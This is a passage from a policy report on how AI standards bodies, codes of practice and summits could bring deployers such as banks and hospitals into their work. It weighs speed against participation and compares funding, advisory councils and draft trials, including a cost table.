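The Commission wants wider participation as well as speed. Guillaume Roty, its head of standards policy, named both as aims of the new regulation at a hearing in March (EESC, 2026). ANEC, in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, accepts that standards should arrive on time but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, puts speed before participation. In its five-phase plan for standards bodies, faster AI standards are the second phase and broader participation is the last.

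That order is risky, because a standard that its users can't apply may need changing soon after publication. The payment card council had to rewrite its encryption deadline within eight months, and might have chosen a realistic date the first time if it had learned of the merchants' problems earlier. The Private Company Council wasn't especially slow either, since its goodwill exception came out less than two years after the council was created. But an exception to one existing rule is a much smaller job than a new standard on AI.

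The effect on speed probably depends on what the new participants are allowed to do. Twenty more experts with the right to reopen every clause would slow JTC 21 down. But a three-month trial could run while the working group dealt with other parts of the draft, and an advisory council could have a fixed deadline to reply. SBS (2025) also supports shared online tools for writing standards, which might save some of the time that extra comments take.

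### Comparing the mechanisms

The mechanisms remove different causes of absence, so a body that picks the wrong one could spend money without attracting any deployers.

| Mechanism | Cost | Power it gives | Cause of absence it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU grants | About €4.2 million a year for four organisations | Drafting and formal Opinions, but no vote | Cost of experts' time |
| Private Company Council | Meetings and staff | Proposals that FASB must answer but can refuse | Little prospect of being heard |
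| Payment card advisory board | Participants pay fees | Advice only | No invitation, little prospect of being heard |
| NFPA travel funding | Most of each official's travel costs | Full committee vote | Travel costs |
| Remote meetings and free drafts | Low | No additional power | Travel costs, secrecy |
| Plain summaries | Low | No additional power | Lack of specialist knowledge, reading time |
| Trial of a draft | About €6,000 per participant in the invented example | Evidence for the committee, but no vote | Lack of committee skills, cost of a long commitment |

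The cheapest solution for a summit is to reserve some invitations, because the host decides who comes and most large companies can pay for two days of travel. A host with 35 company places could keep five for banks, hospitals and other deployers. It would also need to consult them before governments settle the declaration.

A code of practice needs a separate workshop for the companies that depend on the information developers promise under it, followed by a trial. The drafters of the EU code could have asked a few developers to complete the draft documentation form for a real model. Software firms could then have tried to use the completed form to prepare their own high-risk systems. If a firm couldn't tell from it whether the model was suitable for credit scoring, the drafters would have had a concrete reason to keep the list of high-risk uses. A trial would have strengthened the downstream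 firms' case without giving them more bargaining power.

A standards committee needs more than one way to bring in deployers, because its work lasts for years and deployers vary widely in size. Travel money and paid staff time would help a regional hospital. A large bank is more likely to respond to a council whose proposals must receive a written answer. If a clause would cost the bank €500,000 and a council seat takes €20,000 of staff time, joining is worthwhile when the bank sees a better than 4% chance of changing the clause. A committee seat at €100,000 would require a better than 20% chance. A small deployer that stands to lose only €20,000 would still stay away, so unless the council paid some of its members, it would soon consist of large companies.
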